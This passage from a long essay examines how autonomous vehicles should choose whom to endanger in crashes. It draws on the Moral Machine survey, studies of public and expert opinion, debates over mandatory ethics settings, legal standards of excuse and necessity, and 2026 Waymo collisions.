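Lawlor uses this case to support his verdict about the truck, but it does not isolate the risk of death. Operating on a man who has refused would wrong him even if the operation were safe. A pedestrian cannot complain in the same way about every small risk from passing cars, because all driving imposes some risk. The case is good evidence that consent matters in surgery, but much weaker evidence about whether a 1% risk is too high on a road.

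Designers could try a limit on probability, such as forbidding any swerve with more than a 0.5% chance of killing someone outside the lane. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith identified a problem with such limits in 2006. Suppose that avoiding a pile-up takes two swerves, each with a 0.4% chance of killing a different pedestrian. The limit allows each swerve on its own but forbids the two together, because their combined risk is about 0.8%. The car's decision then depends on whether the planner treats the swerves as one manoeuvre or two.

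The problem is larger for a whole fleet. If its cars make 1,000 such swerves, the expected number of deaths is four, and it is 98% certain that at least one pedestrian will die. No single car has broken the limit, but the designers knew almost for certain that their software would kill somebody. They could instead cap the risk for the fleet, say at a 5% chance of any such death in a year, which would allow twelve swerves a year. The thirteenth car would have to stay in its lane and hit the people in front of it, even though the other twelve had swerved in the same situation.

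## What people say the car should do

Philosophers disagree about how a planner should weigh killing against letting die, so some researchers have asked the public. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, a website that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. Visitors saw drawings of an AV with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, and clicked on the one they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories up to December 2017.

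### How the website built its dilemmas

Each dilemma set two groups of one to five characters against each other. The 20 possible characters included a girl, a pregnant woman, a male doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six factors twice each: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. In an age dilemma, for example, the software might put a boy and a woman on one side and a man and an elderly woman on the other.

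Three more factors varied at random in every dilemma: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians had a green signal, a red one or none. With about 1.4 million possible combinations of characters, these factors gave nearly 26 million possible dilemmas, so players hardly ever saw the same one twice.

The test of whether people prefer to save the larger group was narrow. The larger group always contained a match for every member of the smaller one, plus one to four extra characters, who could be pets. Someone who saved a man and a girl rather than one man may have thought only that the girl broke a tie, without believing that harms to different people add up.

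### The average marginal component effect

When a player spares two girls on a crossing and lets two elderly women in the car die, the reason might be the girls' age, their being pedestrians, or the direction in which the car was already heading. Awad and colleagues separated these influences by calculating an average marginal component effect for each factor. This is the probability that players spare a group with a certain feature, minus the probability that they spare a group with the opposite feature, averaged over the other factors. Here is an example with invented figures:

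| Group in the car's path | Choices that spare the younger group | Choices that spare the older group |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 65% (car swerves) | 35% (car stays on course) |
| Older | 75% (car stays on course) | 25% (car swerves) |
| Average | 70% | 30% |

The effect of age is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. In the same table, players choose to stay on course 35% of the time in the first row and 75% in the second, an average of 55%. They choose to swerve the other 45% of the time, so the effect of staying on course is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

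An effect of 0.40 can occur whether all players care about age or only a minority do. Every player might spare the younger group 70% of the time. Alternatively, 40% of the players might always spare it, while the other 60% ignore age and spare each group equally often.

### What the players preferred

The table lists the nine preferences from strongest to weakest.

| Factor | Players tended to spare | Rather than |
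|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans | Pets |
| Number | The larger group | The smaller group |
| Age | Younger people | Older people |
| Law | People crossing legally | People crossing illegally |
| Social status | Executives | Homeless people |
| Fitness | Fitter people | Larger people |
| Gender | Women | Men |
| Role | Pedestrians | Passengers |
| Intervention | Those who survive if the car stays on course | Those who survive if it swerves |

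Players spared the younger group in about three-quarters of the age dilemmas, an effect of 0.49. They preferred staying on course by only 53% to 47%, an effect of 0.06. These players therefore give little support to Lawlor's rule against swerving around people, although none of their dilemmas involved a pavement.

Awad and colleagues also compared how often players spared different characters who were alone on their side of a random dilemma. Players spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult and a cat 16 points less often than an adult, and they spared a criminal less often than a dog.

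The sizes of these effects partly reflect the design of the website. In the main results, an age dilemma always set a younger group against an older one. Awad and colleagues later added dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as elderly people against elderly people, but left them out of the analysis. Age cannot influence a choice between two equally old groups, so each has a 50% chance of being spared whatever the players think about age. The team expected that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, and leave the effect of number unchanged. The effect of age would then drop to about 0.25 even if players' opinions stayed the same.

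The dilemmas also showed players the characters' traits and told them for certain who would die, which is information that no car has. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. One of them, the psychologist Azim Shariff, told Inside Science that similar trade-offs emerge over millions of ordinary manoeuvres, because a car's usual position in its lane will eventually lead to more deaths among either cyclists or passengers. His argument holds for choices between passengers and other road users, but not for choices between executives and homeless people, since no lane position favours one over the other.

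### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 players by how similar their preferences were, and found three groups. The Western group contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin America, France and several places with a history of French influence.

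Southern players had the strongest preferences for sparing women, fit people, the young and people of high status, and the weakest preference for sparing humans over pets. Eastern players had the weakest preferences for sparing the young and people of high status. All three groups favoured pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally, to about the same extent. The comparison used standardised scores, which show how a country differs from the average, so a country can score low on sparing the young even if most of its players' choices favour them.

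Several national statistics correlated with the results. Players in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group, and players in collectivist countries had a weaker preference for saving the young. Players in richer countries, and in those with a stronger rule of law, were less inclined to save people who crossed illegally. Players from countries with more economic inequality treated the rich and the poor more unequally. The preference for saving women was stronger in countries where women's health and survival were better. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its players' choices differed from American ones (a correlation of 0.49).

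The players were volunteers who had found the website, and most were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted their American players to match census data on age, sex, income and education. This barely changed the results, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. They also found that players' age, sex, education, income, politics and religion had little influence on their answers. But reweighting assumes, for example, that women who play the game think like women who don't. Awad and colleagues admit this, and advise policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want.

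Self-selection is a bigger problem for comparisons between countries, because the team reweighted only the United States data. People with the time and internet access to play are probably less typical of the population in a poor country than in a rich one, so some of the differences between countries may come from who played. Awad and colleagues argue that the three groups resemble established maps of world cultures, which would be unlikely if the answers were noise. This is reasonable evidence against noise, but a biased sample can also produce groups that resemble those maps.

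### When equal treatment is an option

The website did not let people answer that a car should ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people have that kind of option. They surveyed 2,352 people in samples that roughly matched the populations of Britain and the United States. Half had to choose, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The others could also answer that cars should treat both groups equally.

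When people had to choose whom to save, their answers matched the Moral Machine's results, and 87.7% chose women over men. When they could choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save many people rather than few.

In their reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, although "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described it just as well. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a second study, where the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people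 who obeyed the law. For half of the questions, support for equal treatment was at least 16 points lower than in the first study. The wording therefore affected the answers, but not enough to explain the large majorities for gender, fitness and status.

Awad and colleagues also argued that players could have ignored age by basing every choice on something else, such as whether the car would have to swerve. If 80% of players had done so, and the other 20% had always spared the younger group, the effect of age would have been 0.20, but it was 0.49. So either the players differed from Bigman and Gray's participants, or many people who reject age as a criterion use it when they see a child and an old man on the screen.

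After a session, the website let players state their priorities on sliders, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who used them, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness and status, but not for age. Status was the only factor on which players' slider answers clearly contradicted their earlier choices. But each slider usually started at an estimate based on the player's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices.

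These answers don't necessarily contradict each other. Someone can believe that a car should have no rule about age and still save the child when two outcomes seem otherwise equal. Bigman and Gray make a similar point about race. If the website had forced players to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have shown a bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

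"Treat them equally" also doesn't specify what the car should do, since tossing a coin, staying in its lane and saving the larger group all ignore age. In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans to choose between two cars. One based its decisions only on the structure of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car had to swerve, while the other also used age, gender and status. The first car got 89.9% of the votes.

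### Whether preferences can settle policy

The British philosopher John Harris objected to the whole project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He accused Awad and colleagues of assuming that once researchers know what the public prefers, manufacturers have moral permission to build it into cars. Harris thinks counting preferences gives no such permission. Even if most people in a town preferred that a car hit a homeless man rather than an executive, their preference would not make it right.

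Awad and colleagues write that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy, and their supplement states that they do not endorse valuing some people above others. But they argue that ethicists' solutions will be useless if people dislike them so much that they refuse to buy AVs. They also predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children in a dilemma, and say that officials who give children no special status should be ready to explain why. Germany, for instance, forbids weighing personal features such as age.

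This makes the data a guide to what people will accept rather than to what is right, though the paper sometimes claims more. It calls the three strongest preferences building blocks for discussing machine ethics and looks forward to machines that follow people's moral preferences without error. Yet it also says that any policymaker is extremely unlikely to let cars discriminate by social status, which players did when forced to choose. Anyone who keeps the preference for larger groups and discards the one for executives is relying on a moral standard that did not come from the data. Harris's objection is right about that standard, and it applies equally to more representative surveys.

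The results have limits even as forecasts of what people will accept. Clicking on a drawing has no consequences for the player, and a person may tolerate a policy that they would not have chosen. Surveys about which cars people would buy measure acceptance more directly.

### Approving of a car and not wanting it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reported six online surveys of Americans in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), their median answer for how cars should behave was 85. Approval depended on how many people would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% of participants thought a car should sacrifice its passenger to save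 one pedestrian.

In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a relative. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on average, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and a family member was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. They gave the algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten pedestrians a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as one to buy.

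The reluctance may depend on who is in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) interprets the third survey as showing that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the harm-minimising car, and notes that most car journeys have only one occupant. But people buy one car for all their journeys, so a parent who usually drives alone may still choose it with the school run in mind.

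Later surveys have found much the same gap between people's moral views about AVs and their buying decisions. *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) cites three, published between 2022 and 2024. In one of these, Sui (2023) surveyed 460 people, who did not want to die to save five others but also did not want five people to die to save one pedestrian. They preferred a car that would minimise pedestrian deaths but limit how far it sacrificed its occupants, and this was also the car they wanted to buy.

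### Inconsistency or a collective-action problem

A simple model shows that people can consistently praise a car and want others to buy it while refusing to own one, though this can look hypocritical. In the model, a country has ten million people who each own a car and also walk. Ten times a year, an AV must kill either its only passenger or five pedestrians. The table gives one owner's yearly risk of dying in such a dilemma.

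| | All other cars minimise harm | All other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's car minimises harm | 1 in a million | 6 in a million |
| Owner's car protects its passenger | 0 | 5 in a million |

Whatever other people do, the owner is safer in a protective car. If everyone therefore buys one, each person's risk is five in a million, compared with one in a million if every car minimised harm. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An owner who cares only about their own survival will want everyone else to have a harm-minimising car but will buy a protective one, which is the pattern Bonnefon and colleagues found. The moral ratings fit this explanation too, because people can admire a sacrifice without thinking anyone has a duty to make it.

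The model also wrongly predicts that people with these preferences would welcome a law making every car minimise harm, since it would reduce their own risk from five in a million to one in a million. In the fifth survey, 376 people rated their agreement with legally enforcing such sacrifices from 0 to 100. Average agreement was highest for cars that could save ten pedestrians, but it was still only about 40. The 393 people in the sixth survey were also reluctant to accept regulation, and their median likelihood of buying an AV was 59 without it and 21 with it.

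The low figure for buying is easy to explain, because a person who keeps an ordinary car escapes the new rule and still benefits, as a pedestrian, when others obey it. Opposition to the law itself needs a different explanation. In the model, anyone who walks less than a fifth as much as the average person is safer if all cars protect their passengers, and many Americans hardly walk at all. Other participants may have distrusted the government, or thought it wrong for the state to require a machine to kill its owner. The surveys did not test these explanations. They do show that a collective-action problem accounts for people's wishes about their own and other people's cars, but not for their views about the law.

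### One setting for everyone, or a choice for each owner

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller used the prisoner's dilemma to argue for a mandatory ethics setting in *Autonomous Cars* (2017). The alternative is a personal setting, which each owner chooses. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. If owners can choose, many will select a setting that protects themselves.
2. Owners who would prefer an impartial setting will then have reason to switch, because they take an extra risk for the sake of people who would not do the same for them.
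3. When most cars protect their passengers, everyone is in more danger than if all cars minimised harm.
4. No owner can change this alone, and voluntary agreements will fail because each person gains by breaking them.
5. The state may impose a rule that is in everyone's interest when free choice would prevent people from getting what they want.

Gogoll and Müller conclude that the law should require every car to minimise harm. They claim this is in people's own interest, even though most would refuse to use a car that might sacrifice them.

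The surveys support the first step, at least for people who imagine travelling with their families. The third step is true in the model above, but only because everyone in it walks equally often and every dilemma sets five lives against one. The rule would leave a person who rarely walks worse off, as it would a motorcyclist whom the car would choose to hit because she wears a helmet. If the rule benefits nearly everyone rather than everyone, the state needs a reason other than self-interest to impose it on those who lose by it.

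In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor propose the kind of dial that Sell rejects, which the passenger would set before the journey. Part of their case is legal. Many legal systems excuse people who save their own lives at a stranger's expense in an emergency, but that excuse doesn't cover a programmer who makes the same choice months earlier, in no danger. With the dial, the passenger, whose life is at stake, makes the decision instead.

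Letting owners choose the setting also brings back the prisoner's dilemma, although a charge on selfish settings could reduce the problem. In the model, a selfish setting lowers the owner's annual risk of death by one in a million and raises expected deaths among other people by five in a million. If officials value preventing a death at €5 million, the charge should be €25 a year. The protection is worth only €5 to the owner at the same valuation, so most owners would choose the harm-minimising setting, while a worried parent could pay for the selfish one. However, €25 means little to a rich person, so the rich would buy their safety at the expense of poorer pedestrians.

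Bonnefon and colleagues raise the practical objection that a mandatory rule could increase deaths by putting people off AVs. In the imaginary country, human drivers might kill 1,000 people a year. If everyone switched to AVs, ordinary crashes might kill only 100, a 90% cut that matches the most optimistic estimate Bonnefon and colleagues cite. A rule that made every car minimise harm would save a further 40 people a year by reducing deaths in dilemmas from 50 to 10. But each 1% of drivers who kept their old cars because of the rule would lead to about nine more deaths a year, so the rule would do more harm than good if it put off more than about 4.5% of drivers.

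The surveys suggest that it could put off many more, but they date from 2015, when hardly anyone had seen an AV, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that opinions might change. People now mostly encounter driverless cars as taxis, so they decide whether to take a ride rather than which car to own, and the operator chooses one setting for its whole fleet. Individuals no longer choose the setting, but an operator that promised to put its passengers first might still attract customers from its competitors. Germany already limits such promises with its rule against protecting occupants by endangering other people.

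### What the experts say

Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 experts, of whom 33 had worked directly on developing AVs and three were regulators. Each expert considered two cases. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either hit it, killing the occupant, or swerve onto the pavement, killing a pedestrian. The interviewers then varied the details, for example by adding people or altering their ages, to see whether the experts would change their minds.

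Thirteen experts kept their original opinions in both cases and eight changed them in both. Another eight changed their opinion in one case, eleven wavered without committing themselves, and six avoided answering. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives at stake, though several did so for practical reasons. One thought a car should steer towards a single person because it is harder to predict how a group will move. Ten said the car must obey the rules of the road, and some of them said this should hold even if more people would die.

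Ten experts also cited responsibility. Eight of these would not let the car swerve onto the pavement, however many occupants it carried, because the occupants, unlike the pedestrian, had accepted the risk of travelling. One applied this even to children, because their parents had put them in the car. Only three experts insisted on protecting the occupants first, but one of them had heard from several companies that this was their highest priority.

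These figures do not show how common each view is in the industry, because the researchers recruited people partly through other participants, most participants worked in Western countries, and the follow-up questions differed between interviews. Five experts thought that a person's character should count, and one would ask how valuable each pedestrian was to society. Bigman and Gray's participants overwhelmingly rejected cars that judge people by their status, so people with professional experience of AVs may still hold views that the public would reject.

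## Whether a car should be held to the same standard as a driver

Nobody expects a driver to weigh up lives in the second before a crash, and people often forgive one who makes the wrong choice, but manufacturers may deserve less forgiveness. In *Between Real World and Thought Experiment*, Schäffner (2020) compares a driver in an emergency with the people who decide how an AV will behave in one. The driver has patchy information and reacts by instinct, while the designers work long before any crash, without time pressure, and can consult lawyers and philosophers. Programming an AV resembles ordinary driving in only two of the eleven features she examines. She also cites Patrick Lin's point that it matters morally whether someone planned an act or did it by reflex.

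This contrast is the basis of the argument for a stricter standard. Haste and fear can excuse a driver's bad choice, but the manufacturer was neither hurried nor afraid. If its car makes the same choice, the manufacturer has to show that the choice was right.

### Excuse and justification

The British philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses in a 1956 lecture. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies being fully responsible.

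Suppose a van pulls out of a side road in front of a car. If the car brakes, it will hit the van, with a 1% chance of killing somebody. If it swerves into the cycle lane, it will miss the van but have a 30% chance of killing a cyclist. (These figures are invented.) The car swerves, and the cyclist dies.

If a person was driving, she was wrong to swerve under both harm minimisation and Lawlor's rule against swerving. But most people would excuse her, because she had less than a second to react when she saw a wall of metal and turned the wheel.

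Now suppose the car was an AV. Its sensors had tracked the cyclist for six seconds, and it swerved because its designers had given too much weight to collisions with large vehicles. Nobody panicked, so the designers would have to justify the swerve, and they can't do that given these figures.

If the cycle lane had been empty, the swerve would have been justified whoever was driving. People may copy a justified act but should not set out to copy an excused one. A developer who trained a planner on recordings of human emergencies could turn forgivable mistakes into a policy.

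Companies can also have excuses. British product liability law, for example, gives a manufacturer a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The argument for a stricter standard therefore rules out only excuses based on haste and fear.

### Deciding in advance

Drivers also make decisions long before an emergency. The woman who hit the cyclist chose her speed, her vehicle and whether to set off after a bad night's sleep. English courts have held that drivers who fall asleep at the wheel are at fault for carrying on when they were tired, even though they could not control the car while asleep. If the woman had been driving at 45 mph in a 30 mph zone, her excuse for the swerve would be much weaker, because she would have helped to create the emergency.

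Drivers have plenty of time to make these earlier choices, so by the same reasoning they should have to justify them too. In practice, few people ask how tired a driver was unless something has gone wrong, and the argument from haste does not support this leniency.

Calling the manufacturer's decision premeditated can also mislead. Someone who plans a murder has a victim in mind, whereas designers choose a general policy and, as Schäffner notes, do not know whom it will affect. They are more like legislators who set a speed limit knowing that some people will die under it. But this comparison doesn't give designers the driver's excuse of having no time to deliberate, since legislators also have time and advice, and people expect them to give reasons.

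The size of a fleet is another reason to hold cars to a stricter standard. Suppose a flaw causes one wrong swerve in every ten million miles. A person with that flaw who drives 10,000 miles a year would make the mistake about once in a thousand years, while a fleet that covers four million miles a week would make it about 20 times a year. Because the fleet's operator could correct every car with one update, it would be inexcusable to leave the flaw in place, even if the first few errors were forgivable.

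In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026) argues that lives are lost because people expect machines to be flawless while accepting about 115 deaths a day on American roads. He cites Waymo's own figures, according to which its cars have 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads. His argument is strong when a government is deciding whether to allow AVs at all, because the alternative is human drivers. It is weaker against a complaint about the swerve into the cyclist, where the alternative is a better-designed AV. A regulator can allow imperfect cars and still require companies to justify or correct a bad rule.

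### How people judge cars and drivers

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people apply different standards to machines. In 2015 the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues published two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In their story, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees a runaway train carrying four miners towards a wall. Switching the train to a side track would save them but kill one other miner. Participants more strongly expected the robot than the man to switch the train, and they blamed the robot more than the man for failing to do so. They generally thought the man was permitted to switch the train, yet they blamed him more for switching it than for doing nothing.

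Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, found smaller differences. In their first study, 184 people watched virtual-reality scenes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and chose which of two actions was more acceptable. Whether a person or software was driving made no significant difference to their choices. In a scene where the car had to hit two pedestrians or go over a cliff with two people inside, passengers were less willing than pedestrians or observers to send it over the cliff.

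The second study showed 368 people simple animations in which staying on course endangered one to four pedestrians and swerving endangered one person, who was sometimes the car's occupant. Among participants who judged as observers, support for swerving rose significantly once two pedestrians were in danger if software was driving, but only once four were in danger if a person was driving. Participants who judged as pedestrians in the car's path also wanted software to swerve into another pedestrian at a lower number of endangered pedestrians than a human driver. These patterns suggest that people expect cars to minimise harm slightly more strictly than human drivers, but the patterns come from complicated statistical interactions, and the type of driver had no significant effect overall.

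A later study, *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell, 2023), found a clear preference for human drivers. Participants read about crashes that had already happened, in which the car had either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or killed one, two or five pedestrians. Each participant read about only a human driver or only an AV, and rated each action from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable).

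In the first experiment, 360 people gave human drivers an average of 3.64 and AVs 3.18. The second had 755 participants and added an AV whose driving system had a name, "Alina". Here are some of its average ratings:

| Outcome | Human driver | "Alina" | Unnamed AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant dies, one pedestrian survives | 3.79 | 3.50 | 3.24 |
| Occupant dies, five pedestrians survive | 4.18 | 4.00 | 3.71 |
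| One pedestrian dies, occupant survives | 3.12 | 2.84 | 2.62 |
| Five pedestrians die, occupant survives | 2.47 | 2.08 | 1.91 |

Participants ranked the four outcomes in the same order for drivers and cars, but rated the unnamed AV about half a point lower on each outcome. The first experiment suggested that people especially admire drivers who sacrifice themselves, but the larger second experiment did not confirm this.

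### Why the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from the questions the studies asked. Kallioinen and colleagues asked people to choose between two actions by the same driver, so a dislike of AVs that lowers both ratings equally would not affect the choice. Someone who gives an AV 3.71 for saving five pedestrians and 1.91 for killing them will choose the same action as someone who gives a human driver 4.18 and 2.47. Their results are therefore compatible with the half-point gap between AVs and human drivers.

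Malle's results are harder to reconcile with that gap. If people expect machines to save the greater number, an AV's disadvantage relative to a human driver should be smaller when it saves five pedestrians than when it saves one. This happened in the first experiment by Mayer and colleagues, but not reliably in the second. It may also matter that the robot was a bystander that could leave the train alone, whereas the AV was going to kill somebody whatever it did. People may expect machines to intervene more readily than humans without applying a different rule to a machine that is already part of the danger.

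Mayer and colleagues suggest that participants may have been lenient toward drivers because drivers have to decide in a split second, while engineers program cars in advance. That would again be reasoning about excuses, but it can't easily explain the whole gap. Naming the system Alina removed nearly half of it, although a name doesn't change how much time the software has to react or how much pressure its designers are under. Participants also rated how justifiable the action was, and an excuse should not change that. But the other end of the scale was "very reprehensible", so some may also have been judging blame.

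People are sometimes more lenient with machines than with humans. For a 2019 paper, Awad and a different group of colleagues asked participants to assign blame when a car controlled jointly by a person and software had killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with manufacturers of such cars. The finding may not apply to robotaxis, which have no human driver to blame.

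### Who acts when the car swerves

A single manoeuvre can involve several parties. According to Volný.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and requested help from a remote worker. The worker gave it wrong information, and the car drove past the bus. Waymo says these workers provide context and suggestions while the software keeps control of the car.

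If machines cannot act intentionally, as Talbot and colleagues argue, blaming the software makes little sense. Schäffner treats a crash algorithm as a decision that people make. But blaming an individual engineer is often unfair, since many people contribute to a learned planner and perhaps none of them chose a particular swerve. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem a responsibility gap. A learning machine may do something that none of its makers could predict or control, so it seems wrong to hold any of them responsible.

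The gap is smaller for a company than for its engineers. A company decides how much testing is enough, collects data from every car and can take the fleet off the road. If its planner swerves in a way nobody foresaw, the company must still explain why it released a planner it could not predict. Regulators share responsibility if they approved or required the rule the car followed. Germany's Ethics Commission took a similar view, shifting accountability from drivers to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the relevant policies and laws.

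American states treat traffic offences by driverless cars differently. Volný.cz reports that police in San Francisco could not use the normal procedure for fines because it requires a driver. Since 1 July 2026, Californian officers have been able to file a notice, which the manufacturer must pass to the state's motor vehicle department within 72 hours, or 24 if somebody could have been hurt. The department can respond by restricting the fleet or suspending its permit, though the notice itself is not a fine. In Texas, the vehicle's owner or the permit holder is responsible for the offence. California's approach fits the argument from scale better, because it treats an offence as evidence about every car that runs the same software.

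### The defence of necessity

Someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm may have a defence of necessity. In 2017 the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio examined whether the British and American versions of this defence could guide the programming of AVs.

In the best-known English case on necessity, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens were adrift in a lifeboat in 1884 with another sailor and a sick cabin boy. After almost three weeks, Dudley and Stephens killed the boy for food, and a ship rescued the survivors four days later. The court ruled that necessity did not justify the killing and sentenced both men to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. The reduction worked much like an excuse, because it lessened the punishment without making the killing right. In 2000, English judges did allow surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation would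 kill the weaker twin, because otherwise both would die. The judges stressed how unusual the facts were.

American law can be more permissive. The Model Penal Code, a model statute from 1962 that has influenced many states, justifies an otherwise criminal act if it prevents a greater harm. Its drafters thought this could cover killing one person to save several.

Advocates of the ethical knob point out that a programmer who is in no danger cannot use an excuse meant for people trying to save their own lives. A justification, however, depends on the options available rather than the chooser's state of mind. If anyone at the scene would be justified in steering a car towards one person instead of five, it is hard to see why writing that instruction a year earlier would be wrong. A manufacturer might therefore be able to defend a harm-minimising car in some American states, but could not rely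 on necessity in England.

The Model Penal Code also limits the defence for people who recklessly or negligently created the emergency. If an AV had only bad options left because it had been going too fast, its manufacturer might be unable to justify even the least bad of them.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles aimed at making AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making the roads safer than they would be without AVs.

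British law already holds people to the standard of a competent and careful driver, and falling below it is the offence of careless driving. The legal standards for people and AVs are therefore nearly the same. In practice, though, the AV standard is stricter than one based on the average real driver, because that average would include drunk and exhausted drivers.

The standard could refer to a level of safety or to a way of driving. If careful and competent drivers would cause 50 deaths over a certain distance and a fleet of AVs causes 20, the fleet easily meets the required level of safety. But if five of those 20 deaths result from mistakes that no careful driver would make, the fleet drove worse in those cases than a careful person would have. The Act's wording favours comparing safety levels, although the Act also requires AVs to have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

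Schäffner thinks it implausible that people should tolerate new types of accident just because the total has fallen. That view is too strong if the only alternative is to go back to 50 deaths, but it is a good reason to keep fixing the cars. The problem is also practical. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving, but that they also get in the way of emergency services and have close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

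The standard is of little help in a crash dilemma. Careful and competent drivers have no agreed way of choosing whom to hit, and courts make allowances for drivers in a sudden emergency. The Act does not specify whether to compare an AV's action with what a good driver would do by reflex or with what she would do given time to think. In the case of the van and the cyclist, the swerve might be acceptable if judged against a reflex, but would be unacceptable if judged against a considered decision.

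The Act does make an authorised company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how the car drives itself, and a person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for it. But this system is not yet fully in place. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027 and allow passenger pilots earlier. LBC's *Waymo self-driving car wakes London street at 4am* (2026) reported in May that ministers had not set an official date for changing the rules on driverless taxis. *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* (Lewis, 2026) reported that there were still drivers on board when Uber and the British firm Wayve began carrying passengers in London in September.

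### Reactions to collisions in 2026

People sometimes blame automation before they know who was driving. On 27 June a Waymo car hit a motorcyclist in south London, and many Bluesky users treated a photograph of the scene as proof that AVs are dangerous. O'Malley (2026) says in a blog post that Waymo told him an employee had been driving manually, though he relies on the company's word for this.

Elliott's *'Driverless’ taxi crashes into London crime scene as detectives probe double stabbing* reported a similar case in April, in which a car described as fully autonomous broke through a police cordon. Waymo said that a human had been driving and had since been suspended, and that its software would have stopped. The claim about the software is open to doubt, since the article also mentions a driverless Waymo that ended up at a crime scene in Atlanta.

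Crash totals can also mislead people about fault. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counts 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, but the Waymo was stationary in 82 of them.

The reaction to a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January was more informative because nobody disputed that software was driving. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a child ran towards a school from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off, with a crossing guard and several other children nearby. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

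The Autopian's *A Self-Driving Waymo Hit A Kid* asked whether it is reasonable to expect an AV to avoid crashes that a human would probably have had. That question concerns the number and severity of crashes. Waymo's estimate is relevant to it, although The Robot Report pointed out that the estimate is difficult to verify without a video.

Federal investigators also planned to examine how Waymo intended its software to behave near schools at busy times, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026). HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* described the issue as whether 17 mph was a responsible speed, whatever the posted limit. A low crash rate does not show whether the speed was responsible, because a fleet may be safe on average and still drive too fast past schools.

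Waymo's comparison does not settle this question either, because the imaginary human was in the same situation and only reacted more slowly. By a rough calculation, a slightly lower starting speed would have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is about 16, so the car would have stopped in time from about 16 mph if the child's position and the braking distance had been the same.

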